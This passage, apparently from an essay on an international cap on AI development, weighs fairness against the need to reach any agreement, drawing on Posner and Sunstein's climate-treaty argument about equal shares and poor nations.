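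Once a treaty was in force, a government that had accepted equal shares because they were convenient would want to renegotiate as soon as it felt safer or its bargaining position improved, while one that thought them just would have a reason to keep to them. Before a treaty exists, however, a strong belief in equal shares could make agreement harder. Posner and Sunstein warned that poor nations that are especially vulnerable to climate change may lose the most if insistence on principle prevents an agreement. If uncontrolled AI is as dangerous as supporters of a cap believe, a poor country might do better to accept equal percentage cuts now, with a schedule for moving towards equal shares per person, than to hold out for its full share and get no cap.
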